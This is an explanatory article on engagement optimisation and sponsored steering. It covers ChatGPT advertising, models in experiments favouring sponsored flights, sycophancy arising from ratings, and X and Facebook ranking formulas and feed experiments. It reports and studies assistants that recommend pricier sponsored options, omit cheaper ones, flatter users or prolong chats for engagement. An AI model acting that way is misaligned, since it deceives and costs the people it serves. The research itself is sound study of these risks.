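# Engagement optimisation and sponsored steering in conversational AI assistants

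## What do engagement optimisation and sponsored steering mean?

Engagement optimisation means choosing or training a system's output to increase engagement, which is people's measured activity on a service, such as clicks, replies, viewing time, messages sent or days returned. Sponsored steering means moving a user's attention or choice towards an option because someone pays for it. Both practices are familiar from social media feeds and search engines, which are funded largely by advertising. They are now relevant to AI assistants (programs that answer in conversation) because ChatGPT carries advertisements too. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* describes the trial.

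A person who wants a cheap flight to Lisbon cannot ask a feed to find one. For each user, the feed scores the posts and videos it holds. Someone who has been reading about Lisbon may see clips of trams and beaches because people with similar habits watched those clips to the end. This is a measure of engagement, and it does not help the person find a flight. An airline can also buy a slot between two clips.

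A search page takes the request and returns links to fares. An airline can pay to appear above a cheaper one that the ordinary ranking would put first. Ranking by engagement can also change the order, by favouring pages that people click often over pages with low fares.

A chat assistant replies in a few sentences, perhaps naming two flights and recommending one. A sponsor's payment could place a labelled advertisement below the reply or change which flight the assistant recommends. Optimising for engagement could lead the assistant to end with a cheerful question about hotels, which keeps the conversation going whether or not the traveller needs one. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, published on Schneier on Security, warns that the user cannot know whether the recommended airline really was the best one or whether the company behind the assistant earns a kickback for each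 mention. The reply may also leave out rival fares, at least some of which a search results page would show.

### Either practice can exist without the other

Engagement optimisation can occur without advertisers. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that a platform that aims only to make its users happy can still make them less happy, because it infers what they want from what they do. A subscription service also has a financial reason to track what users do, because customers who lose interest do not renew. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that developers owe users a duty of loyalty like a trustee's, and that commercial assistants can conflict with this duty wherever engagement, retention or satisfaction figures shape how developers tune them.

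An assistant can steer users towards sponsored products without being optimised for engagement. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up an imaginary booking service that earns extra commission when customers buy from certain airlines. Its system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is normally hidden from users, included a mild instruction to favour those airlines. Such a service gains nothing from a long chat, so a short reply naming the sponsored flight would serve it just as well.

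Advertising income encourages both engagement optimisation and sponsored steering, since a person who stays longer sees more advertisements and a person who buys makes each advertisement worth more. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises separately that advertisements do not influence the answers, which the company calls answer independence, and that the company does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. A company could keep either promise and break the other. For example, an assistant could give neutral answers but lengthen them to show more advertisements beneath them.

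### How an assistant produces an answer

The developer trains an assistant before the traveller uses it. The assistant starts as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It processes text in tokens, units such as a word or a piece of a word. The developer then trains the model on example conversations, from which it learns to write only the assistant's part. In the next stage, preference training, people compare or rate responses, and often a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The developer adjusts the assistant to produce responses that score well.

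When the request for a flight arrives, the service assembles the text that the model will continue: the conversation so far, the system prompt and sometimes web pages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, divides the hidden instructions into system messages from OpenAI and developer messages from whoever builds the application, and notes that users may be unaware of either. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes how a service usually adds web pages. The service converts the query into a numerical form, retrieves the best-matching documents, sometimes re-ranks them, and pastes them into the prompt.

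To write the reply, the model then computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle until the reply is complete. Because the software usually picks with some randomness, the same request can produce different recommendations on different tries.

Ranking is narrower than generation. A feed or search engine orders items that already exist, so moving an airline's listing up the page doesn't change its wording. According to *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026), generation determines both what information appears and how it appears in a single process. The paid part doesn't need a separate slot. The assistant also has more information about what the person wants. Search advertisers bid on fixed keywords, whereas *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) emphasises that a person's wants keep evolving during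 a conversation. After a few messages, the traveller may have mentioned a small child and a fear of missed connections, and a reply can present the more expensive flight as the answer to both. However, retrieving web pages also involves ranking, so an assistant that searches inherits whatever steers the search.

### Three places where steering can act

Steering can occur beside the answer, inside it, or in the model's training. Beside the answer, it works through placement, which means showing a paid item earlier or more prominently without changing its description. Examples include a paid link at the top of a results page and a labelled hotel advertisement beneath a reply about Lisbon. The reply itself is still organic content, which means results, posts or answers that nobody has paid to have selected.

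Inside the answer, steering becomes persuasion. The assistant can name the sponsored flight and skip a cheaper one, call one airline comfortable and the other basic, or leave out a baggage fee. The payment may act through the system prompt or through the choice of retrieved pages. No single reply need show any sign of it, since each sentence might be one that the model would have written anyway. Qiu and Mei therefore define commercial influence by comparison with a baseline:

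P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

In this formula, x is the product, u the user's preferences, c the context and π the commercial intervention. The term after the minus sign is the probability that the assistant recommends the product, or the user selects it, without the intervention. If an assistant recommended an airline in 20 of 100 runs without payment and in 35 of 100 with it, the influence would be 15 percentage points.

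This definition is broader than sponsored steering because it also covers platforms that favour their own products and third parties who manipulate web pages to get mentioned. It also depends heavily on the baseline. Qiu and Mei concede that commercial framing is hard to distinguish from a model's existing biases, and an outsider can rarely run the assistant without the payment.

The training objective, the quantity that developers adjust the model to raise, is even less visible. A developer who rewarded responses that led to long conversations would be practising engagement optimisation, while rewarding responses that led to purchases from advertisers would be sponsored steering. The system prompt would contain no sign of either, and the tendency could affect every answer. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users cannot audit for it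 because they have no access to the training data or the fine-tuning.

OpenAI has also made promises at this level. Its Model Spec of October 2025 barred the assistant from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money wonders about upgrading, and a compliant reply suggests that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) restates the commitment as an intention to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Applying that standard requires a judgement about which time is beneficial, which can't be made from the amount of time alone. The document also repeats a pledge never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in OpenAI's own products. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces OpenAI's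 October 2026 revision, which reorganised the Model Spec around five values.

### Why the measurements are only proxies

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has emptied. The guest may love chips or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away, and a host who looks only at consumption cannot tell which.

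Their model formalises this ambiguity. A user consumes items one at a time. After each item, there is a probability q that the user still has something to gain from continuing; if not, all further items are worthless. Each item also has a probability p of triggering an impulse to take the next one, whether or not that item is worthwhile. An average session therefore contains 1/(1 − q) worthwhile items, followed by p/(1 − p) impulsive ones.

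In an invented example, a worthwhile item brings 2 units of benefit on average, and every item takes time worth 1 unit. With q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the user consumes six items on average, five of them worthwhile, and gains 4 units overall. If the platform finds more compulsive content and p rises to 0.8, sessions lengthen to nine items but the user's gain drops to 1 unit. If it instead finds content that stays rewarding for longer, with q at 0.875 and p still at 0.5, sessions also average nine items, but the user gains 7 units. A platform that records only session length cannot tell these two cases apart. If p rises to 0.9 with q at 0.8, the user is worse off for visiting at all, which is how the model accounts for heavy users who abruptly quit.

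Optimising for a target also changes what people make. In the model of *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), creators respond to engagement-based ranking by adding tricks to their content. If all users are alike and the content has some baseline value for them, users end up worse off than if the platform had recommended items at random. With two types of user, they can end up better or worse off. These are theorems about simplified platforms, so they show that the harm is possible, but not how common it is.

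A thumbs-up rating expresses the user's judgment more directly than a click does, but that judgment can be poorly informed. The traveller rates the reply before taking the trip, and cannot mark it down for omitting a cheaper flight they don't know about. Ratings can also reward replies that merely please the user. This is one route to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

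### When a sponsor's gain is the user's loss

A sponsor's payment does not by itself make the user worse off. If the sponsoring airline also has the cheapest suitable flight, steering towards it does the traveller no harm and saves some searching. Qiu and Mei acknowledge that people with limited attention may benefit from a system that shows them relevant products. OpenAI says that the best advertisements are useful and entertaining and help people discover things. It adds that advertising lets more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying.

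The harm begins when payment leads the assistant to steer the user away from a better option. Wu and colleagues list seven conflicts between what benefits the user and what benefits the company. Some cost the user money, as when the model recommends a predatory loan or the more expensive of two equal products. Others deprive the user of information, as when the model hides a flaw in the sponsored product or doesn't disclose the sponsorship. Others are nuisances, as when a user asks to buy from one seller and the model brings up another, or when it recommends a paid service for a task it could have done itself.

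Lange sets a lower threshold for wrongdoing. On the fiduciary view, a developer can breach its obligations to a user without harming them, much as an adviser who takes a secret commission does wrong even if the investment performs well. Experiments can measure whether recommendations and choices change, and by how much, but they can't settle this disagreement about what counts as wrongdoing.

### How to read the experiments

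To find out whether payment changes a recommendation, researchers have to rule out other reasons for it. A randomised experiment does this by assigning the treatment at random. With enough people in each group, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the treatment. Wu and colleagues used a similar method on models, drawing the sponsored airlines at random for each trial so that a model's bias towards a particular brand could not be mistaken for compliance with the sponsor.

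In that experiment, the models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight to well-off users 64.1% of the time on average, and to poorer users 48.6% of the time. Subtracting one rate from the other gives a gap of 15.5 percentage points. The higher rate is also 32% greater than the lower one, which sounds twice as large but describes the same result. Each rate has a 95% confidence interval that extends between six and seven percentage points on either side. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

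Many outcomes, such as wellbeing and political attitudes, have no natural unit, so researchers report effects on them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely a quantity varies between people. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. If daily time on an app averages 60 minutes with an SD of 30, an effect of 0.1 SD is three minutes. On a wellbeing scale, the same effect would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Nobody would notice a change that small in a friend, and an experiment with two equal groups needs a little over 3,000 participants in total to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

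## How does a feed ranked for engagement choose what people see?

X, known as Twitter until 2023, offers the clearest view of engagement ranking because it is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, analysed the first release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* and found the same kind of design that most major platforms use. The steps are therefore much the same elsewhere, though the settings differ.

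### From a pool of posts to a screen

When a user opens X's main feed, called For You, the service first gathers candidate posts. The 2025 version collected about 1,700 for each request, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Some came from accounts the user followed, and the rest came from strangers, whose posts the software found using models of the user's interests. Later steps mostly reorder or remove these posts, so a post that the first step misses has little chance of appearing.

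A machine-learning model trained on records of past engagement then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each post, such as liking, replying to or reposting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post, applies some corrections and ranks the posts by their totals. In the 2025 code, for example, the default settings multiplied the total for a stranger's post by 0.75, and the total for a stranger's reply by 0.75 twice.

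Before scoring posts, the 2025 version filtered out duplicates, posts the user had already seen and anything older than 48 hours. After scoring, optional filters could remove posts that Grok, X's language model, had labelled as spam, gore, violence or adult content. The software then inserted advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow at fixed positions among the ranked posts.

Advertisements can also change the order of the organic posts around them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walkthrough of the code that X released in August 2026, describes software that rearranges the ranked posts so that advertisements appear only beside content that is safe for brands. This benefits advertisers, although none of them has paid to move a particular post up or down.

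### The scoring formula

The score of a post for one user is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is the weight that the platform gives to that action. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the two play different roles. The probabilities are forecasts, which can be more or less accurate. The weights are the platform's judgement of how much each action is worth.

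In 2023, Twitter's weights included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a photograph of a Lisbon tram and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. Counting only those two actions, the photograph scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 13.5 = 0.077. A post claiming that tourists are ruining Lisbon has a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.285. It ranks above the photograph, although the user is more than three times as likely to like the photograph.

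The weights apply to predictions about what one user will do, not to actions that have already happened. In 2026 people mistakenly claimed that one report of a post to the moderators cancels 468 likes, because the weight for a report was −234 and the weight for a like was 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula contains no count of likes or reports, and that a rare action needs a large weight for its tiny probability to affect the ranking.

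### How X's ranking has changed

In the 2025 release, X kept the weighted sum but withheld the weights. All 30 had a default value of zero, and X set the real values elsewhere. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that in January 2026 X published a new system built on a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that its engineers had adapted from Grok-1. According to X's description of the code, this model ranks posts from followed accounts and strangers together, and the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

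X published weights again in August 2026, and Li and Gao report that the weight for a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5. Under the new weights, the complaint about tourists still scores higher than the photograph, but by a smaller margin, 0.115 to 0.060. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the model now makes about sixty predictions per post, and the weight for a reply rises to 20 when the post is original and its author and the user follow each other. If both Lisbon posts met those conditions, the complaint would score 0.415 and the photograph 0.090.

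The new formula also adds 0.004 for each second a user is predicted to spend viewing a post. This weight is small, since 125 seconds of predicted viewing add only as much as a like predicted with certainty. In 2023, Narayanan had credited Twitter with using a formula that appeared to ignore whether users paused over a post, since rewarding pauses promotes things that people can't help staring at.

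Payment has affected organic ranking too. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts by Twitter Blue subscribers by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. This was sponsored steering, with the author as the sponsor. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) relays a suggestion that US regulators might require labels on such posts. Doubling a post's score doesn't double its audience, and Narayanan notes that only Twitter could know how much reach subscribers gained. Bekavac and Mayer found that the explicit multipliers no longer ran in the 2025 version. An author's paid status was still an input to the ranking model, but the published code did not show what effect it had.

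### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found Twitter's 2023 weights in its documentation and called the formula very similar to Facebook's "MSI", short for meaningful social interactions. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made such interactions the goal of its News Feed in January 2018. He promised more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and media, and expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

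The Wall Street Journal reported Facebook's scoring system in September 2021, using internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The documents also suggested a commercial motive, since comments and other activity had declined during 2017.

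Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. No experiment tested that estimate, but it matches the prediction in *Clickbait vs. Quality* that creators adapt to whatever a ranking rewards.

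Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The charge in the documents was narrower and concerned the kind of post the scoring encouraged. On that point, a Facebook engineering executive said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to counter them. Facebook had also changed some of the scoring by then. In 2020 it stopped promoting health and civic posts on the basis of one prediction about onward resharing, though an internal note said that Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it materially reduced MSI. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence,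 while their activity on the site did not fall.

### Whether people want what they engage with

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. A feed ranked for engagement serves revealed preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether it also serves stated ones. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, excluding advertisements. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

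The tweets that Twitter's ranking chose expressed 0.47 SD more anger than those in the newest-first feed, and 0.24 SD more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. The ranked tweets also made readers feel slightly worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. These were reactions immediately after reading single tweets. Measuring lasting effects on attitudes would need a different kind of experiment.

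For each tweet, the researchers also asked whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. People rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher overall than those in the newest-first feed (by 0.06 SD), but they rated its political tweets lower than the newest-first feed's political tweets (by 0.18 SD). Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed as a whole made people spend more time on the service.

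The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The comparison also mixes the effect of ranking with the effect of adding strangers' posts, which the ranked feed could include and the newest-first feed could not. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) avoided the second problem by studying only posts from accounts that people followed. It compared the values that 715 US users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values that the posts expressed. The posts available from followed accounts broadly matched users' values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values that the ranking promoted among those posts correlated slightly negatively with users' own, at −0.15. The mismatch was clear for Democrats (−0.23) and close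 to zero for Republicans (−0.04). A replication found a slight match for Republicans.

Replies may explain part of this. Posts that people liked or reposted matched their stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. If people reply in order to object, a formula that weights replies heavily will show them more posts they object to. The evidence for this is thin because the researchers recorded 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which implies only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test.

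Li and Gao read replies in almost the opposite way, as a sign of thought, because a reply takes more effort than a like. Among tweets about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement with tweets linking to low-credibility sources and 46% for high-credibility sources. In their simulation of Twitter's algorithm, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility tweets relative to others, and sometimes increased it. Holding a tweet back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations worked better. That remedy relies on replies being thoughtful, but a single probability of a reply covers both a traveller asking which tram goes to the castle and someone insulting the photographer. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the guest's empty bowl of potato chips. Both readings of replies can therefore be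 right about different replies.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also built an alternative feed from the roughly twenty tweets that each participant had rated. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 depending on whether the participant wanted to see more like it, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less partisan than Twitter's and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness.

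However, the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side. The new feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards opponents as before. Milli and colleagues found that this feed and Twitter's did not differ significantly in how they affected readers' views of their own side or their opponents.

The result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected, because it may have contained few polite tweets from political opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the feed contained far less hostility without shifting further towards the reader's own side. Earlier work on Facebook had found that stated preferences reduced favouritism when the groups were racial or religious, so the trade-off may be specific to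 politics.

### Why platforms still rank for engagement

Messing notes that people who stay longer see more advertisements and leave more data for choosing which ones to show them. In a feed with one advertisement for every ten posts, a user who scrolls through 50 extra posts creates five more slots to sell. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* observes that keeping people entertained is too vague a goal to decide between two posts. The software can instead calculate predicted likes and replies for each post.

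A platform that gives up engagement may lose income, but the loss need not be large. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated a switch to a newest-first feed using data from Italian Twitter and found a modest fall in reposts. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed real users' feeds for six months, using several rankings meant to reduce hostility. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

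Platforms also have a reasonable defence of engagement ranking itself. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, and Milli's participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. Twitter said in a post on the blog of the machine-learning library TensorFlow (2019) that its surveys showed users were more satisfied when the best tweets came first, and that they were more likely to return. Twitter was describing its own surveys, but its account is consistent with the small overall preference in Milli's independent study.

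Platforms use more than clicks to rank posts. Eighteen experts from seven major platforms, whose conclusions Milli and colleagues summarise, agreed that many platforms ask users about individual posts, train models to predict the answers and include those predictions in the ranking. They also agreed that this can improve retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a large negative weight to the chance that a user would mark a post as uninteresting, and the 2026 code reserves a slot in the feed for a survey.

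Retention is a better guide than session length because it falls when heavy users become fed up and quit. However, it does not distinguish people who return out of habit from those who return gladly. Surveys can, but people answer them far less often than they click, which makes the answers harder to predict. The ranking therefore still relies mainly on engagement.

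## What happened when researchers changed people's feeds?

Milli and colleagues measured how people felt right after reading individual tweets. Four experiments instead changed people's feeds for a week or longer to test whether ranking has more lasting effects on their politics. The results seem at first to contradict one another.

All four measured affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political party and the opposing one. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). According to Stray and colleagues, the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year over four decades. A change of one or two points is therefore small for one person but equals a few years of the national trend.

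### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments during the 2020 US election. In the best known, Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December, while a control group kept the ranked feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). Reason's *Our News Feeds, Ourselves* (2023) notes that critics such as Frances Haugen had been pushing for this kind of change.

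The volunteers were heavier users than most. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average US monthly active user, according to a briefing on the science news site Scimex.

People whose feeds were no longer ranked spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active on them. They saw less uncivil content, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues detected no change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes over the three months.

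Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. Removing reshared posts cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and lowered people's knowledge of the news, without a significant effect on polarisation. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023), researchers reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. These users saw less uncivil language and more content from the other political side, but none of eight attitude measures changed detectably. The Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, introduced the results by suggesting that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarisation.

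### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

An experiment like this compares chronological order with whatever ranking the platform is using at the time. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, known as "break glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the control group's feed partway through the experiment.

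Outsiders know little about the measures. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* reports that Meta gave the full list to the congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol, but that the committee never published it. A leaked memo describes twelve. Some reduced a post's distribution in proportion to how likely the software rated it to be hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60% likely to be hate speech would lose 60% of its distribution.

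Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets. From election day until early March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi's team concluded that the emergency measures might explain a considerable part of that difference.

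By a rough calculation, ordinary ranking would still have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than chronological order. If the chronological feed's share of such content is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was 59.1, and undoing a 24% cut raises that to about 78. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the measures began nearly six weeks into a thirteen-week experiment, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

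The objection applies less directly to the finding on attitudes. If Facebook's ranking was milder than usual, giving it up was a smaller change, and the experiment could have missed an effect that ordinary ranking has, though nobody has shown that it did.

Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Guess and colleagues, in their reply, agreed that their results held only in comparison with the ranking Facebook was using at the time. They said that their overall conclusions stood, and that they had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking might give different results. Meta told the editor of *Science*, which had published the study, that it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers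 had not discussed them much.

Meta funded the study and supplied twelve of its co-authors, though it had no right to approve the text. According to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the project's evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned against using it as a model for future work. Repeating the experiment now would not establish what happened in 2020, because Meta has since changed how it handles misinformation and ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025.

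The comparison still shows that removing the ranking had no detectable effect on these volunteers' politics that autumn. But it could not supply the evidence needed for the paper's broader suggestion that algorithms may not be the root cause of rising polarisation.

### Turning X's ranking on as well as off

Guess and colleagues tested only the removal of ranking. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both adding and removing it, without X's cooperation. In 2023, X let users choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, and 85% said they had kept to their assigned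 feed always or most of the time.

At the start, 76% of the participants used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments. One switched ranking on for some of the people who had been using the chronological feed, and the other switched it off for some of those who had been using the ranked feed. The remaining participants in each experiment kept the feed they had.

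Switching people from a chronological feed to a ranked one raised an index of their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD). It also moved an index of their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD towards conservative positions (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Of the people switched to the ranked feed, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The people who were switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to hold a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president.

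Switching ranking off had no comparable effect. Engagement fell by 0.06 SD, which could be due to chance, and the index of political views barely changed. Affective polarisation and party allegiance did not change detectably in either direction, which agrees with the Meta study.

### Why switching off did not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues favour an explanation based on the accounts that people follow. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their ranked and chronological feeds. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Conservative posts appeared about 20% more often and liberal posts 3% more often.

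Some people who saw these activists in the ranked feed then followed them. After seven weeks, 11.7% of people who were switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase in the number of activists people followed came entirely from conservative activists.

A chronological feed is built from the accounts a person follows, so it still includes accounts they followed because of ranking. The researchers checked what people's chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the experiment. In the group that had spent seven weeks with ranking, those feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. If these people had gone back to chronological order, they would still have seen much of what ranking had introduced.

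The ranked feed had been suggesting accounts to its long-standing users for months or years before the researchers moved them to the chronological feed. Switching off the ranking did not make them unfollow the accounts they had found through it. The same may be true of the Facebook and Instagram users in 2020, but Guess and colleagues did not test this by moving users from a chronological feed to a ranked one.

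The positive result comes from the smaller part of the sample. Only 1,206 people started on the chronological feed, split into groups of 626 and 580, and the researchers could see which accounts 556 of them followed. The researchers found no effect of switching off, but a lack of participants does not explain this, because 3,759 people took part in that comparison.

People had also chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a college degree and used X more. When Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to resemble each other, the asymmetry remained, but reweighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. Someone who turns ranking off may want more control over what they read, and might react differently when it comes back on.

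Engagement ranking does not necessarily favour conservatives elsewhere. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argued that X's software promoted highly engaging political content, which happened to be conservative in that setting. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects also depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. Their data cannot separate the effect of engagement ranking from that of the owner's preferences, and X has since replaced its ranking system.

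### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching a feed to chronological order changes nearly everything about it at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed how one kind of post was ranked and left the rest of X's ranking in place. They recruited Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign, and 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. The researchers left every feed unaltered for the first three days. For the next seven, a browser extension intercepted each participant's For You feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored the political posts before the page appeared.

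The model checked posts for eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. Before the intervention, about one post in ten did.

Piccardi and colleagues ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so that participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, raising exposure to such posts by 23%.

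By the end of the study, participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both confidence intervals narrowly exclude zero (the first group's is 0.15 to 4.06), so either result alone would be weak evidence. Chance is a less likely explanation for both results together, because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects of similar size. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect of the extension on their use of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

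In surveys shown inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale, while those who saw extra ones reported about five points more. These emotional differences were no longer detectable in the survey after the study.

The researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and took this as a sign that a platform could demote hostile posts without losing much engagement. However, people who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they viewed, compared with 0.74% in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it is large enough for a platform to notice.

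Political posts as a whole attracted more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile posts attracted no more than moderate political posts. A feed ranked for engagement could therefore show people more hostility simply by showing them more politics.

### Five other rankings for six months

From September 2024 to February 2025, Stray and colleagues tested five feed rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, three of which had won a competition among researchers. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings.

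| Ranking | What it did to the feed | People |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | 1,312 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | 1,400 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position | 1,391 |
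| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | 1,433 |
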